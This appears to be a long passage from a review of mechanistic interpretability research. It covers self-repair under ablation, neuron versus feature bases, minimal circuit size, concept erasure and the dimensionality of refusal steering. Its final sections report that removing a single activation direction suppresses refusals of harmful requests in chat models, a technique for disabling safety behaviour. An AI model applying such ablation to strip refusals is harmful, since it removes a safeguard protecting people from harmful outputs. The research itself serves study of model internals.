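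The second mechanism is erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. When a researcher removes the head, the neurons stop subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 looks like repair, but the neurons were already cancelling it before the head was removed.

A few neurons can account for much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons. In over 40 percent of cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect. The neurons that compensate change with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16 percent of the selected tokens. Many other neurons also shifted slightly, but their changes largely canceled out.

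Backup heads are closer to redundancy in the usual sense. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, some heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. Other heads are mostly inactive while these main heads are intact, but take over the copying when a researcher ablates them. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the main heads normally read, the backups started copying names on the Mary and John sentences too. Both groups seem to respond to the same earlier signal that a name is needed, and the main heads seem to cancel that signal by copying the name first.

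Rushing and Nanda tentatively generalize this into the "iterative inference" hypothesis, in which each layer improves a running guess and does whatever work remains. They also give evidence against it, since heads that perform very common operations, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to undergo self-repair.

None of the three mechanisms requires a second copy of the information. Normalization and erasure involve no substitute, and a backup head may read the same upstream signal as the head it replaces. If a researcher has to remove four heads to stop a model from copying a name, all four may have been reading the same signal.

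### What a small drop can mean

The table uses made-up scores to show what each explanation predicts. "Partner" means the other copy, the backup head or the erasing neurons, depending on the row.

| What the head does | Direct effect | Drop after removing the head | Drop after removing the head and its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds one of two copies, either of which is enough for a later unit that adds 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
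| Adds 1, and a backup adds 0.7 when it is gone | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Adds 1, and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Removing the head alone can't show whether it is irrelevant or redundant, or whether later components back it up or erase its output. To detect compensation, researchers can measure the head's direct effect by freezing every later component at its original value and then removing the head. If the score falls by 1 with the later components frozen and by 0.3 with them free, those components made up the remaining 0.7. Freezing everything except the normalization factor shows how much of the compensation is only rescaling.

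However, a component with no direct effect can still matter. A head that works at an earlier token has no direct effect on the final prediction, because its information must pass through another head. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects. Freezing also has a drawback, because it combines later components' outputs from the intact run with an earlier state that would never have produced them.

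Joint ablation is the better test for copies, because the loss should be much larger when both are gone. The experiment on mice used the same logic, silencing one side of the brain and then both. But joint ablation requires knowing which components to remove together, and even a small model has thousands of pairs of heads. Checking which later components have larger direct effects after a single ablation would narrow the search for backups, but copies that are already active may not change at all. The 2021 study's finding that no single GPT-2 head was strongly implicated in subject-verb agreement could therefore reflect either a few hidden partners or many small contributors.

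McGrath and colleagues did not determine whether layer 20 restored only the answer's score or also information that other layers use. They say it would take experiments with multiple ablations to find out. They also warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ranking components by the damage from ablating each one alone would place some of the most important ones too low.

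### Whether neurons are the right unit to count

Counting units makes the most sense if each unit does one job. If neurons mix unrelated concepts, the number a researcher has to remove may depend more on which concepts happen to share neurons than on how widely the network spreads the information. Many researchers therefore switched to learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders, but several studies from 2026 argue for going back to neurons.

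There is a mathematical reason to single neurons out. A researcher could rotate the axes of the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, with almost no change to the outputs, so the stream's individual entries have no special status. The same rotation fails inside an MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Each neuron also writes to the residual stream in a simple way, by adding one fixed vector multiplied by its activation, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

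*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay by Cammarata, reports preliminary audits of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

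Cammarata argues that many apparent mixtures are extensions of one concept. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". It is hard to decide how far such a chain can extend before it counts as two concepts. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations count, and advises against treating it as firm.

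*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, though the prompts have only the name in common. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron that passes this test could still contribute different concepts on different inputs.

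Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used ablation to test how many neurons matter at a time. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the experts each token passed through raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. They also report that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

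That result is one point on a weakest-first curve for one model. In a later post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore look more concentrated by share but less concentrated by number. Neither figure measures how many neurons one fact or behavior needs, since a model can use a different small set for every token.

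Neurons have been fairly useful units for studying particular behaviors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior. That is a small number for a language model, but well above the 18 neurons that, with one attention head, carried most of the signal in pythia-1b. The two counts come from different methods, so the gap doesn't show that one model spreads the information more widely.

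Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a behavior can depend on many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits a model that combines several different clues to reach an answer better than one that stores identical copies of the answer. Self-repair could still inflate the number of neurons, because some of them may contribute nothing until the others are changed.

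## Finding the smallest set of components that carries a behavior

Removing components measures how much damage a behavior can withstand. Activation patching instead measures how few components a researcher has to copy from another run before the output follows that run. Every copied value comes from a real input, so the researcher doesn't need to choose a neutral replacement value. But later components still respond to the patch, so self-repair can affect this count too.

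### From one prompt pair to a circuit size

Researchers call the task with Mary and John indirect-object identification. One of He and colleagues' base prompts begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". In the donor prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". They copy the outputs of a chosen set of attention heads at the last token, "to", from the donor run into the base run. The patch succeeds if the model then gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

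Repeating this over many prompt pairs gives the success rate of the set S, written μ_S. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose rate exceeds a threshold τ:

M_τ = min |S|, over all sets S with μ_S > τ.

Any set that exceeds the threshold is a sufficient set.

Each patch is scored only by whether it changes the answer, so a head can contribute to the answer and still score zero when patched alone. Suppose the model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", patching any one of three heads reduces that lead by 1.5, and the effects add. Patching one head leaves "Mary" ahead by 2.5 and patching two leaves her ahead by 1, but patching all three puts "John" ahead by 0.5. The size of the circuit therefore depends partly on how large the lead was before patching.

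GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern. He and colleagues picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and patched all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. Patching the best single head succeeded 7 percent of the time, the best pair 47 percent, the best three 90.5 percent and the best four 98 percent.

The three heads in the smallest set are S-inhibition heads, whose outputs keep later heads from copying the repeated name. The set includes none of the heads that copy a name to the output, although several were among the 14 candidates. Those heads still contribute to the behavior, but patching the S-inhibition heads changes their outputs, so they don't need to be patched themselves. A sufficient set can therefore control a behavior while leaving out components the behavior requires. This set also leaves out any computation at earlier tokens, such as detecting that a name has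 appeared twice, because the patch changes only the last token.

### Networks that behave alike

The cleanest comparison uses the small recurrent networks that track whether a count is odd or even. He and colleagues trained 30 of them, each with six hidden units, on sequences of six binary digits. All 30 answer correctly on all 64 possible sequences, so they behave identically on inputs of that length.

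To patch a network, He and colleagues fed it three digits, replaced the values of some of its hidden units with values from a run on three other digits, and then fed it the last three. If the base run began with 101 (even), the donor run began with 100 (odd) and the last three digits were 010, the unpatched answer would be "odd" and a successful patch would give "even". At a threshold of 90 percent, the circuit size was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks that behave correctly can evidently differ in how many units carry the running count.

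Language models differ in the same way. He and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six were at least 98.9 percent accurate on the names task. The task required three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. The five also had a different training recipe from GPT-2 small, so the seed alone may not explain this difference.

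Ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which also differ only in their seed, varied more. Two runs needed exactly one head for the names task, four needed two, and three needed three. In the tenth, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads, so the true minimum is between three and five. The table shows the smallest sets found for four of the ten runs at a threshold of 90 percent.

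| Run | Accuracy on names | Best single head on names | Heads for names | Heads for agreement | Heads for pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 28.9% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 23.6% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The agreement prompts were phrases such as "The teacher near the doctors", and the correct next word in the gender prompts was "she" or "he". Seed 8 needs fewer heads than seed 5 for names but more for the other two tasks, so whether a network is compact or spread out depends on the task. On a fourth task, completing a pair of random words that had appeared earlier in the prompt, four runs needed 12 heads, and in the other six the search found no sufficient set of 12 or fewer.

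He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with between 0.36 and 7.6 billion parameters. Three Qwen models could name a country's capital at least 99.9 percent of the time. Of these, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, and the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed three each. So, at least on this task, the size of the circuit does not steadily rise or fall with the size of the model.

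### Changes during training

The circuit size can also change as one network trains, even while its accuracy stays nearly constant. In the original Pythia-160m run, accuracy on the names task stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. The smallest sufficient set found grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times.

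A fall from 93 to 29 percent reflects a large change in how the network does the task, but other changes in circuit size are much less meaningful. In one of the reseeded GPT-2 models, the best pair of heads had success rates of 95.8, 93.7, 94.4, 94.0 and 96.3 percent at five successive checkpoints. With the threshold at 95 percent, the circuit size went from two heads to three and back to two, although the pair's success rate stayed within a 2.6-point range.

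Across ten Pythia runs and four tasks, He and colleagues compared 161 pairs of successive checkpoints whose accuracies differed by less than two points. The circuit size at a threshold of 90 percent changed in 66 pairs, while the head with the largest average effect changed in only 21. Many of the size changes may therefore be small shifts around the threshold that leave the same head with the largest effect. Reporting the success rate of the best set at each size, along with the circuit size, would make it easy to tell these small shifts from larger changes.

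### How many trials it takes to know the size

We can measure the effort of establishing a circuit's size in trials, where one trial is one patch on one prompt pair. This effort can differ widely between circuits of the same size. Two of the reseeded GPT-2 models have a circuit size of two, but confirming that two heads were enough took a median of 391 trials in one and 72,728 in the other.

The difference comes from how close each pair is to the threshold. One succeeds 97.5 percent of the time and the other 90.5 percent, and the threshold is 90. To confirm that a set's true rate is above τ by a gap of Δ, with a chance of at most α of asserting a false claim, a test that is sure to confirm true claims needs an average of at least about

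2τ(1 − τ) × ln(1/α) / Δ²

trials when the gap is small. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the minimum. This is the familiar arithmetic of polling, where the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample.

He and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 small by setting the threshold at different distances below the success rate of the best three-head set, with α at 5 percent.

| Gap, in percentage points | Minimum average number of trials | Median number of trials used |
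|---|---|---|
| 4 | 397 | 4,458 |
| 2 | 1,441 | 11,080 |
| 1 | 5,456 | 31,983 |
| 0.5 | 21,194 | 98,648 |
| 0.25 | 83,496 | 399,209 |

Their test needs more trials than the minimum, partly because it isn't known in advance which of 470 candidate sets will pass, but it can still concentrate trials on the promising ones. The claim "at most three heads are enough" is true if any one set of up to three heads passes, even if all the others fail. They therefore average the evidence over the candidates. Multiplying the evidence instead, which would amount to estimating every candidate's rate, took 5 to 143 times as many trials in the language models.

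Showing that no pair of heads is enough to carry a behavior requires testing every pair, although ruling out any one pair usually takes few trials. A pair that succeeded at least 90 percent of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1 percent of the time, so two failures are enough to discard it. Qwen2.5-3B has 165,600 pairs of heads, and ruling them all out on the names task took 331,200 trials, compared with 100 to confirm that a set of six heads was enough.

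(The chance of error doesn't build up over all those pairs. If the claim is false, some particular pair really is sufficient, and the test can only go wrong by discarding that pair.)

For the instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues used a search to propose sets of heads and a pilot study to estimate their success rates. Before running the main trials, they wrote down each claim and how many trials it should take. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims, and 89 percent of the trial counts fell within the predicted range. The three failures were all for the smallest model at a threshold of 98 percent. Its most-tested sets succeeded about 98.0 to 98.1 percent of the time, and 200,000 trials weren't enough to show that any of them was above the threshold. The upper and lower bounds on circuit size matched in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For the largest model, they could show only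 that the names task takes between two and seven heads, because checking every pair would have taken too much computation.

Sets that fall just short of the threshold often pass when their rate is estimated from a batch of 100 prompts. With a true rate near 90 percent, the standard error is 3 percentage points, which is too large to reveal a shortfall of half a point. Choosing the best of many candidates makes this worse, because the highest score is often partly due to chance.

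The Pythia runs gave a broader sample of 855 claims that one fewer head would be enough. Each claim was false for every set the search had proposed. Estimates from 100 prompts accepted 12 percent of the claims, and the search's own estimates, from the 256 prompt pairs it had used to choose the sets, accepted 151 (18 percent). The sequential test accepted a false claim in 0.1 percent of 171,000 simulated runs. The errors all make circuits look smaller than they are, so published sizes based on small batches are probably too low where a set only just passed.

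### Why the true minimum is hard to find

Even with unlimited prompts to remove sampling error, there would still be many sets to check. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, and Qwen2.5-3B has almost 32 million. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a clever algorithm could avoid most of that work. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. One of their problems, which closely resembles circuit size, is to find at most k neurons that, when patched, make the network give the donor's output on every input in a given collection.

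Finding the smallest set of components that carries a behavior is provably NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The problem remains hard even if we look only for small sets. Checking every set of k components out of n takes roughly nᵏ tests, and under another standard conjecture, no general method can avoid an exponent that grows with k. Approximation is also hard, since no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

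The proof for a related problem, finding the smallest part of a network that gives the right output by itself, shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose we want to know whether a crowd contains three people who all know one another. We can build a network with one neuron for each person, plus one for each pair of acquaintances that fires only if both people's neurons fire. The output neuron fires only if at least three acquaintance neurons fire. A working part with eight neurons (the input, the output, three people and three acquaintances) exists exactly when three people all know one another. Finding k such people instead of three is a well-known hard problem, and a fast way to find the smallest working part of any network would solve it too.

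In practice, researchers use shortcuts, and these often find a set that is minimal but not the minimum. A minimal set stops working if any component is removed, while the minimum is the smallest sufficient set. Suppose head A is enough alone, and so are heads B and C together. A search that starts with all three and removes A first will end with B and C, because it can't remove either without losing the behavior. The resulting set has two heads, although the minimum has one.

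Even a minimal set can be hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is tractable to find a weaker "quasi-minimal" circuit, in which at least one neuron is known to be essential and the others may be superfluous. One popular method removes components one at a time and keeps each removal if behavior hardly changes. They argue that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would help explain why such methods often return circuits with unnecessary parts. A reported minimum is therefore best read as an upper bound on the size of the smallest set, unless someone has ruled out every smaller set.

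These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier than the ones in the proofs. The GPT-2 results are encouraging. When He and colleagues checked all 10,296 pairs of heads in each of the six models, no pair beat the best pair from the 14 heads they had started with. Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic, citing the uneven record of existing search methods. Both could be right, because a layer has far more neurons than heads, and an exhaustive search can only handle sets of about two or three heads.

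### What the number depends on

The difference in circuit size between GPT-2 small and the reseeded models depends little on the threshold. At both 50 and 90 percent, the circuit has three heads in GPT-2 small and two in the others. At 95 percent, it has four of the 14 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, two in three of the reseeded models, and three in the other two. The exact sizes are more sensitive to the threshold. GPT-2 small's best three heads pass 90 percent by only half a point, so a threshold of 91 would have made its circuit size four.

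We can learn more about the encoding from the number of sets that pass than from their size alone. In each of the five reseeded models, exactly one pair out of 10,296 passes at 90 percent. If the model had more than two interchangeable copies, and changing any two could change the answer, several pairs should pass. The result is evidence against that arrangement but compatible with two heads that each supply part of the signal, or with two copies that both have to change.

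The choice of prompts also limits what we can conclude from a set's size. The names task used 12 sentence templates, and a set that suffices for those may not suffice for sentences with a different structure. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish circuits that match the network on a fixed collection of inputs from those that match it on every input. For parts of a network that work alone, they prove that finding the second kind belongs to a harder class of problems. The parity networks have unusually few possible inputs, so He and colleagues could test them all.

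Two networks with the same circuit size may work differently, so matching sizes are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models with about a billion parameters on indirect-object identification and reports that they differ in which heads carry the signal and in the type of attention pattern those heads have.

Finally, the number of components depends on what counts as one component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looked for circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components that all six shared: 14 whole MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. Tasks that use different features inside the same block or head will always appear to share it. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to each task. Even a single attention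 head is a large unit. In Pythia-160m, each head produces 64 numbers at every token, so copying one head can change the state along as many as 64 directions, and the circuit size doesn't measure how many of them the answer depends on.

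## Counting the directions that must be removed

Directional ablation gives a finer count than circuit size, because it works on single directions instead of whole attention heads. It removes a state's position along a chosen direction and leaves the rest of the state alone. For a direction r of length 1, the edited state is

x′ = x − (r · x) r,

where r · x is the position of x along r. Subtracting 3d from the toy network's plural state was an example.

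To remove several directions at once, a researcher stacks them as the rows of a matrix V and computes

x′ = x − Px, with P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹V.

Px is the part of the state that lies in the subspace the directions span. The formula assumes that no direction is a combination of the others. Removing the directions one after another gives the same result as the formula only if they are perpendicular. For example, if the state is (2, 1) and the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). Removing (0.6, 0.8) from that leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along (1, 0). The formula avoids this by removing the whole plane that the two directions span.

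Here, the difficulty of an intervention is the dimension of the smallest subspace whose removal achieves the goal. The goal can be that no classifier can read a concept from the state, or that a behavior stops, and the two can give different counts.

### One direction or dozens

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove gender from word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words. They trained a linear classifier to separate male-associated from female-associated words, projected out the direction it used, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated these steps, a method they named iterative nullspace projection (INLP). After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

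Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used a single projection to protect against linear classifiers about as well as INLP does. Their method, mean projection, removes the direction that joins the averages of the two classes. INLP did better on one test of biased word associations, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that its extra rounds remove subtler traces of gender, partly because most of the effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed.

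Using a classifier to choose which directions to remove can raise the count from one to two, as a small example shows. Let s be +1 or −1, let n be unrelated noise that averages zero, and let two units hold (s + n, n). The best linear classifier subtracts the second unit from the first, which recovers s exactly. Projecting out that direction, (1, −1), leaves (n + s/2, n + s/2), so a new classifier can still partly predict s. Projecting out (1, 1) as well leaves nothing. But the average state is (1, 0) when s is +1 and (−1, 0) when s is −1. These averages differ only in the first unit, and removing that unit leaves (0, n), which does not depend on s.

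### Equal class averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this works in general. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average state:

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i,

where X is the state and Z is the class. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the state's entries, so its average score for a class depends only on the class's average state. If the averages are equal, the classifier has nothing to work with.

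With k classes, the class averages can differ from the overall average along at most k − 1 independent directions, because those differences sum to zero when weighted by how common each class is. Removing k − 1 dimensions is therefore always enough to make the class averages equal, and a two-class concept never requires removing more than one.

Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least, measured by mean squared distance:

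x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

Here W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, Q picks out the rescaled directions that correlate with the class, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The three methods treat the example differently.

| Method | Dimensions removed | What remains of (s + n, n) |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 2 | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | 1 | (0, n) |
| LEACE | 1 | (n, n) |

The number of rounds an iterative method needs therefore depends partly on the method. INLP needs a second round here because the best classifier uses the second unit to cancel noise, so the classifier's direction differs from the one that separates the averages.

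The number of directions LEACE removes depends on the data. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine text in which "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then reveals the grammatical number, so removing all the information about number would also remove the information about which verb it is. Real text has weaker correlations of the same kind. A nonlinear code can cause the opposite error, making the count too low. The product code's class averages are already equal, so LEACE would remove nothing from it, although the state contains the whole bit.

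### Removing what a model might use

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test which grammatical information BERT, an early language model, uses to predict words. If removing a property makes the model's predictions worse, the model was presumably using that property. One control removes the same number of random directions, and the other gives the true labels back to the model and retrains its last step to see whether accuracy recovers.

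Before any directions were removed, BERT predicted 94.1 percent of words correctly when it could see them in its input. Removing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) took 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.9 percent, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7 percent. A probe could tell where phrases began and ended with over 80 percent accuracy, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. The method could therefore distinguish information that BERT used at that point from information that a probe could read but BERT didn't use.

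Erasing syntactic role, such as subject or object, required removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional state. Hardly anything was left, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the experiments with INLP and the newer methods.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after as many random directions |
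|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role (41 classes) | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Syntactic role | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Mean projection removed as many directions as LEACE and gave similar results. (Both counts are one per class, so they include one more direction than can be independent.)

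With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties, probably because the directions were counted without allowing for overlap. Random directions hardly ever coincide, so removing 779 of them erases all 768 dimensions of the state. INLP's directions must overlap if they outnumber the dimensions, which may have left a little of the state intact. The control is uninformative when both removals destroy nearly everything. With LEACE, removing random directions did almost nothing, so the drop from removing the chosen ones is much better evidence that BERT uses the property.

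The removal method can also change which layer seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech, labeled with 18 tags, from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still beat the majority guess, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

Two methods that remove the same number of dimensions can do different amounts of damage. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several larger models. In LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't correct for correlations between features. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect.

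In Pythia 12B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits from guessing by word frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do at least as well as that guessing. Some of the damage probably occurred because later layers received states unlike any in their training.

These methods remove only linear information. After the 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the subsequent layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A model that keeps working after a linear erasure may therefore still be using the concept.

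### Steering dimensionality

If the aim is to control a behavior, directions should be counted by their effect on what the model does rather than by whether a classifier can use them. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress it. Adding a vector from the subspace these directions span should induce the behavior, and removing the subspace should suppress it.

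They score each intervention by the share of responses that are coherent and show the intended change. Let S(k) be that share when the subspace has k dimensions. A behavior has steering dimensionality t if its scores pass two tests, both for adding and for removing:

- monotonic gain: S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k below t
- saturation: S(k) ≈ S(t) for k above t

Scores of 40, 70, 90 and 91 percent for one, two, three and four directions would give a dimensionality of three. The scores also have to be high, because an intervention that never works would score equally low for any number of directions and pass both tests at t = 1.

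Wang and colleagues applied the tests to refusal, in which a chat model declines a request. Refusal became the standard example of one-direction control after *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported it in 13 models. A later study by He and colleagues confirmed in five models, with 120 to 200 trials each, that removing one direction stops more than 90 percent of refusals of harmful requests.

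Wang and colleagues compared this safety-triggered refusal with general refusal, where an instruction tells the model to turn down every request, even harmless ones. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In both models, one direction was enough to control safety-triggered refusal and more directions added little, but even five did not reliably control general refusal. In Llama, the results of adding vectors stopped improving at about three dimensions, and removing the subspace never worked well. In Qwen, removing the subspace affected refusal but also made many responses incoherent. The subspace for safety-triggered refusal also did little to suppress general refusal.

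The comparison is confounded because Wang and colleagues took the directions for safety-triggered refusal from the model's state at the end of a request, before it answered, but took those for general refusal from its state at the end of a finished answer. That later state may reflect what a refusal looks like more than what led the model to refuse. A fairer test would compare the model's states before it answers the same harmless questions, with and without the instruction to refuse. Until someone runs that test, "more than five" is best read as a failure of these particular subspaces, since a better-chosen subspace might need fewer dimensions.

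### Directions needed and directions that work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict the one-direction result. Using an optimization method, they searched the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for whole regions of directions that each control refusal. The regions are cones, meaning all the directions that come from adding some perpendicular basis vectors b₁, …, b_N with weights that are never negative:

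λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0.

They found such cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Steering dimensionality is the number of directions needed at once, while a cone's dimension measures the variety of directions that each work alone. A single direction can therefore be enough even when the cone has several dimensions.

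A toy model shows how the variety can arise. Suppose the model refuses when two units add up to more than 4, and the state is (3, 3) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones. Removing either unit from (3, 3) leaves a total of 3, below the cutoff, and removing any direction between the two axes leaves even less. Adding a vector of length 5 along any of these directions raises the total for (0, 0) to at least 5. Every direction in that quarter of the plane therefore stops refusal when removed and causes it when added, so the directions form a two-dimensional cone even though later layers depend on only one number, the total.

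If five units shared the signal equally, a cone spanning all five axes would work only if removing a fifth of the signal were enough for the intervention to succeed. Directions near the cone's edges should then be the least effective, and those edges should be less effective in larger cones. Wollschläger and colleagues found that their least effective directions got worse as the cones gained dimensions, but this could also be because larger cones are harder to optimize.

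They also argue that refusal involves several separate mechanisms. Removing one of two perpendicular directions early in the network changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers, so the two were not independent. They therefore searched for directions where removing one leaves the others unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect.

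This is evidence against all the directions being versions of one, but the toy model's two units would pass the same tests. Removing one unit leaves the other unchanged, and removing both lowers the total more than removing either alone. Separate inputs to a single decision can therefore look like separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimized all the directions on the same target responses, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

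### How the count depends on the choices behind it

Wang and colleagues used three methods to extract their subspaces from differences between paired states. All three gave effective control over safety-triggered refusal in Qwen, but in Llama, principal component analysis (PCA) did not. PCA subtracts the average difference before looking for the main directions of variation.

PCA subtracts the average first, which can remove the direction of interest. For example, the average of the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA picks the direction of the second entry, where the differences have opposite signs. Singular value decomposition, which skips the subtraction, picks the direction of the first entry, which the differences share. A researcher who tried only PCA on Llama might have concluded that one direction was not enough.

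Loss of coherence can also distort the count. In Qwen, removing three or five dimensions made responses less coherent, which lowered the score even for safety-triggered refusal. The monotonic test can then fail because the larger subspace contains something else the model uses. Removing equally active but unrelated directions would help show how much of the loss is specific to refusal.

The choice of prompts may matter most. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and similar responses. The categories included harmful requests, questions with missing information, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B-it, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

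Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, both for requests it should refuse and for ones it should answer. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in four of the non-safety categories. But removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reduced refusal broadly. Whether removing one direction is enough therefore depends on which prompts were used to compute it.

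All of these results would follow if each direction were an equal mix of one shared part and one part of its own. Any two directions would then have a cosine of 0.5, and adding any of them would push the state equally far along the shared part. Removing one would take out only half of the shared part from a state in another category, and averaging all 11 would mostly cancel the separate parts. Joad and colleagues found similar evidence with sparse autoencoders, in which a core of features was common to many categories and a long tail was specialized.

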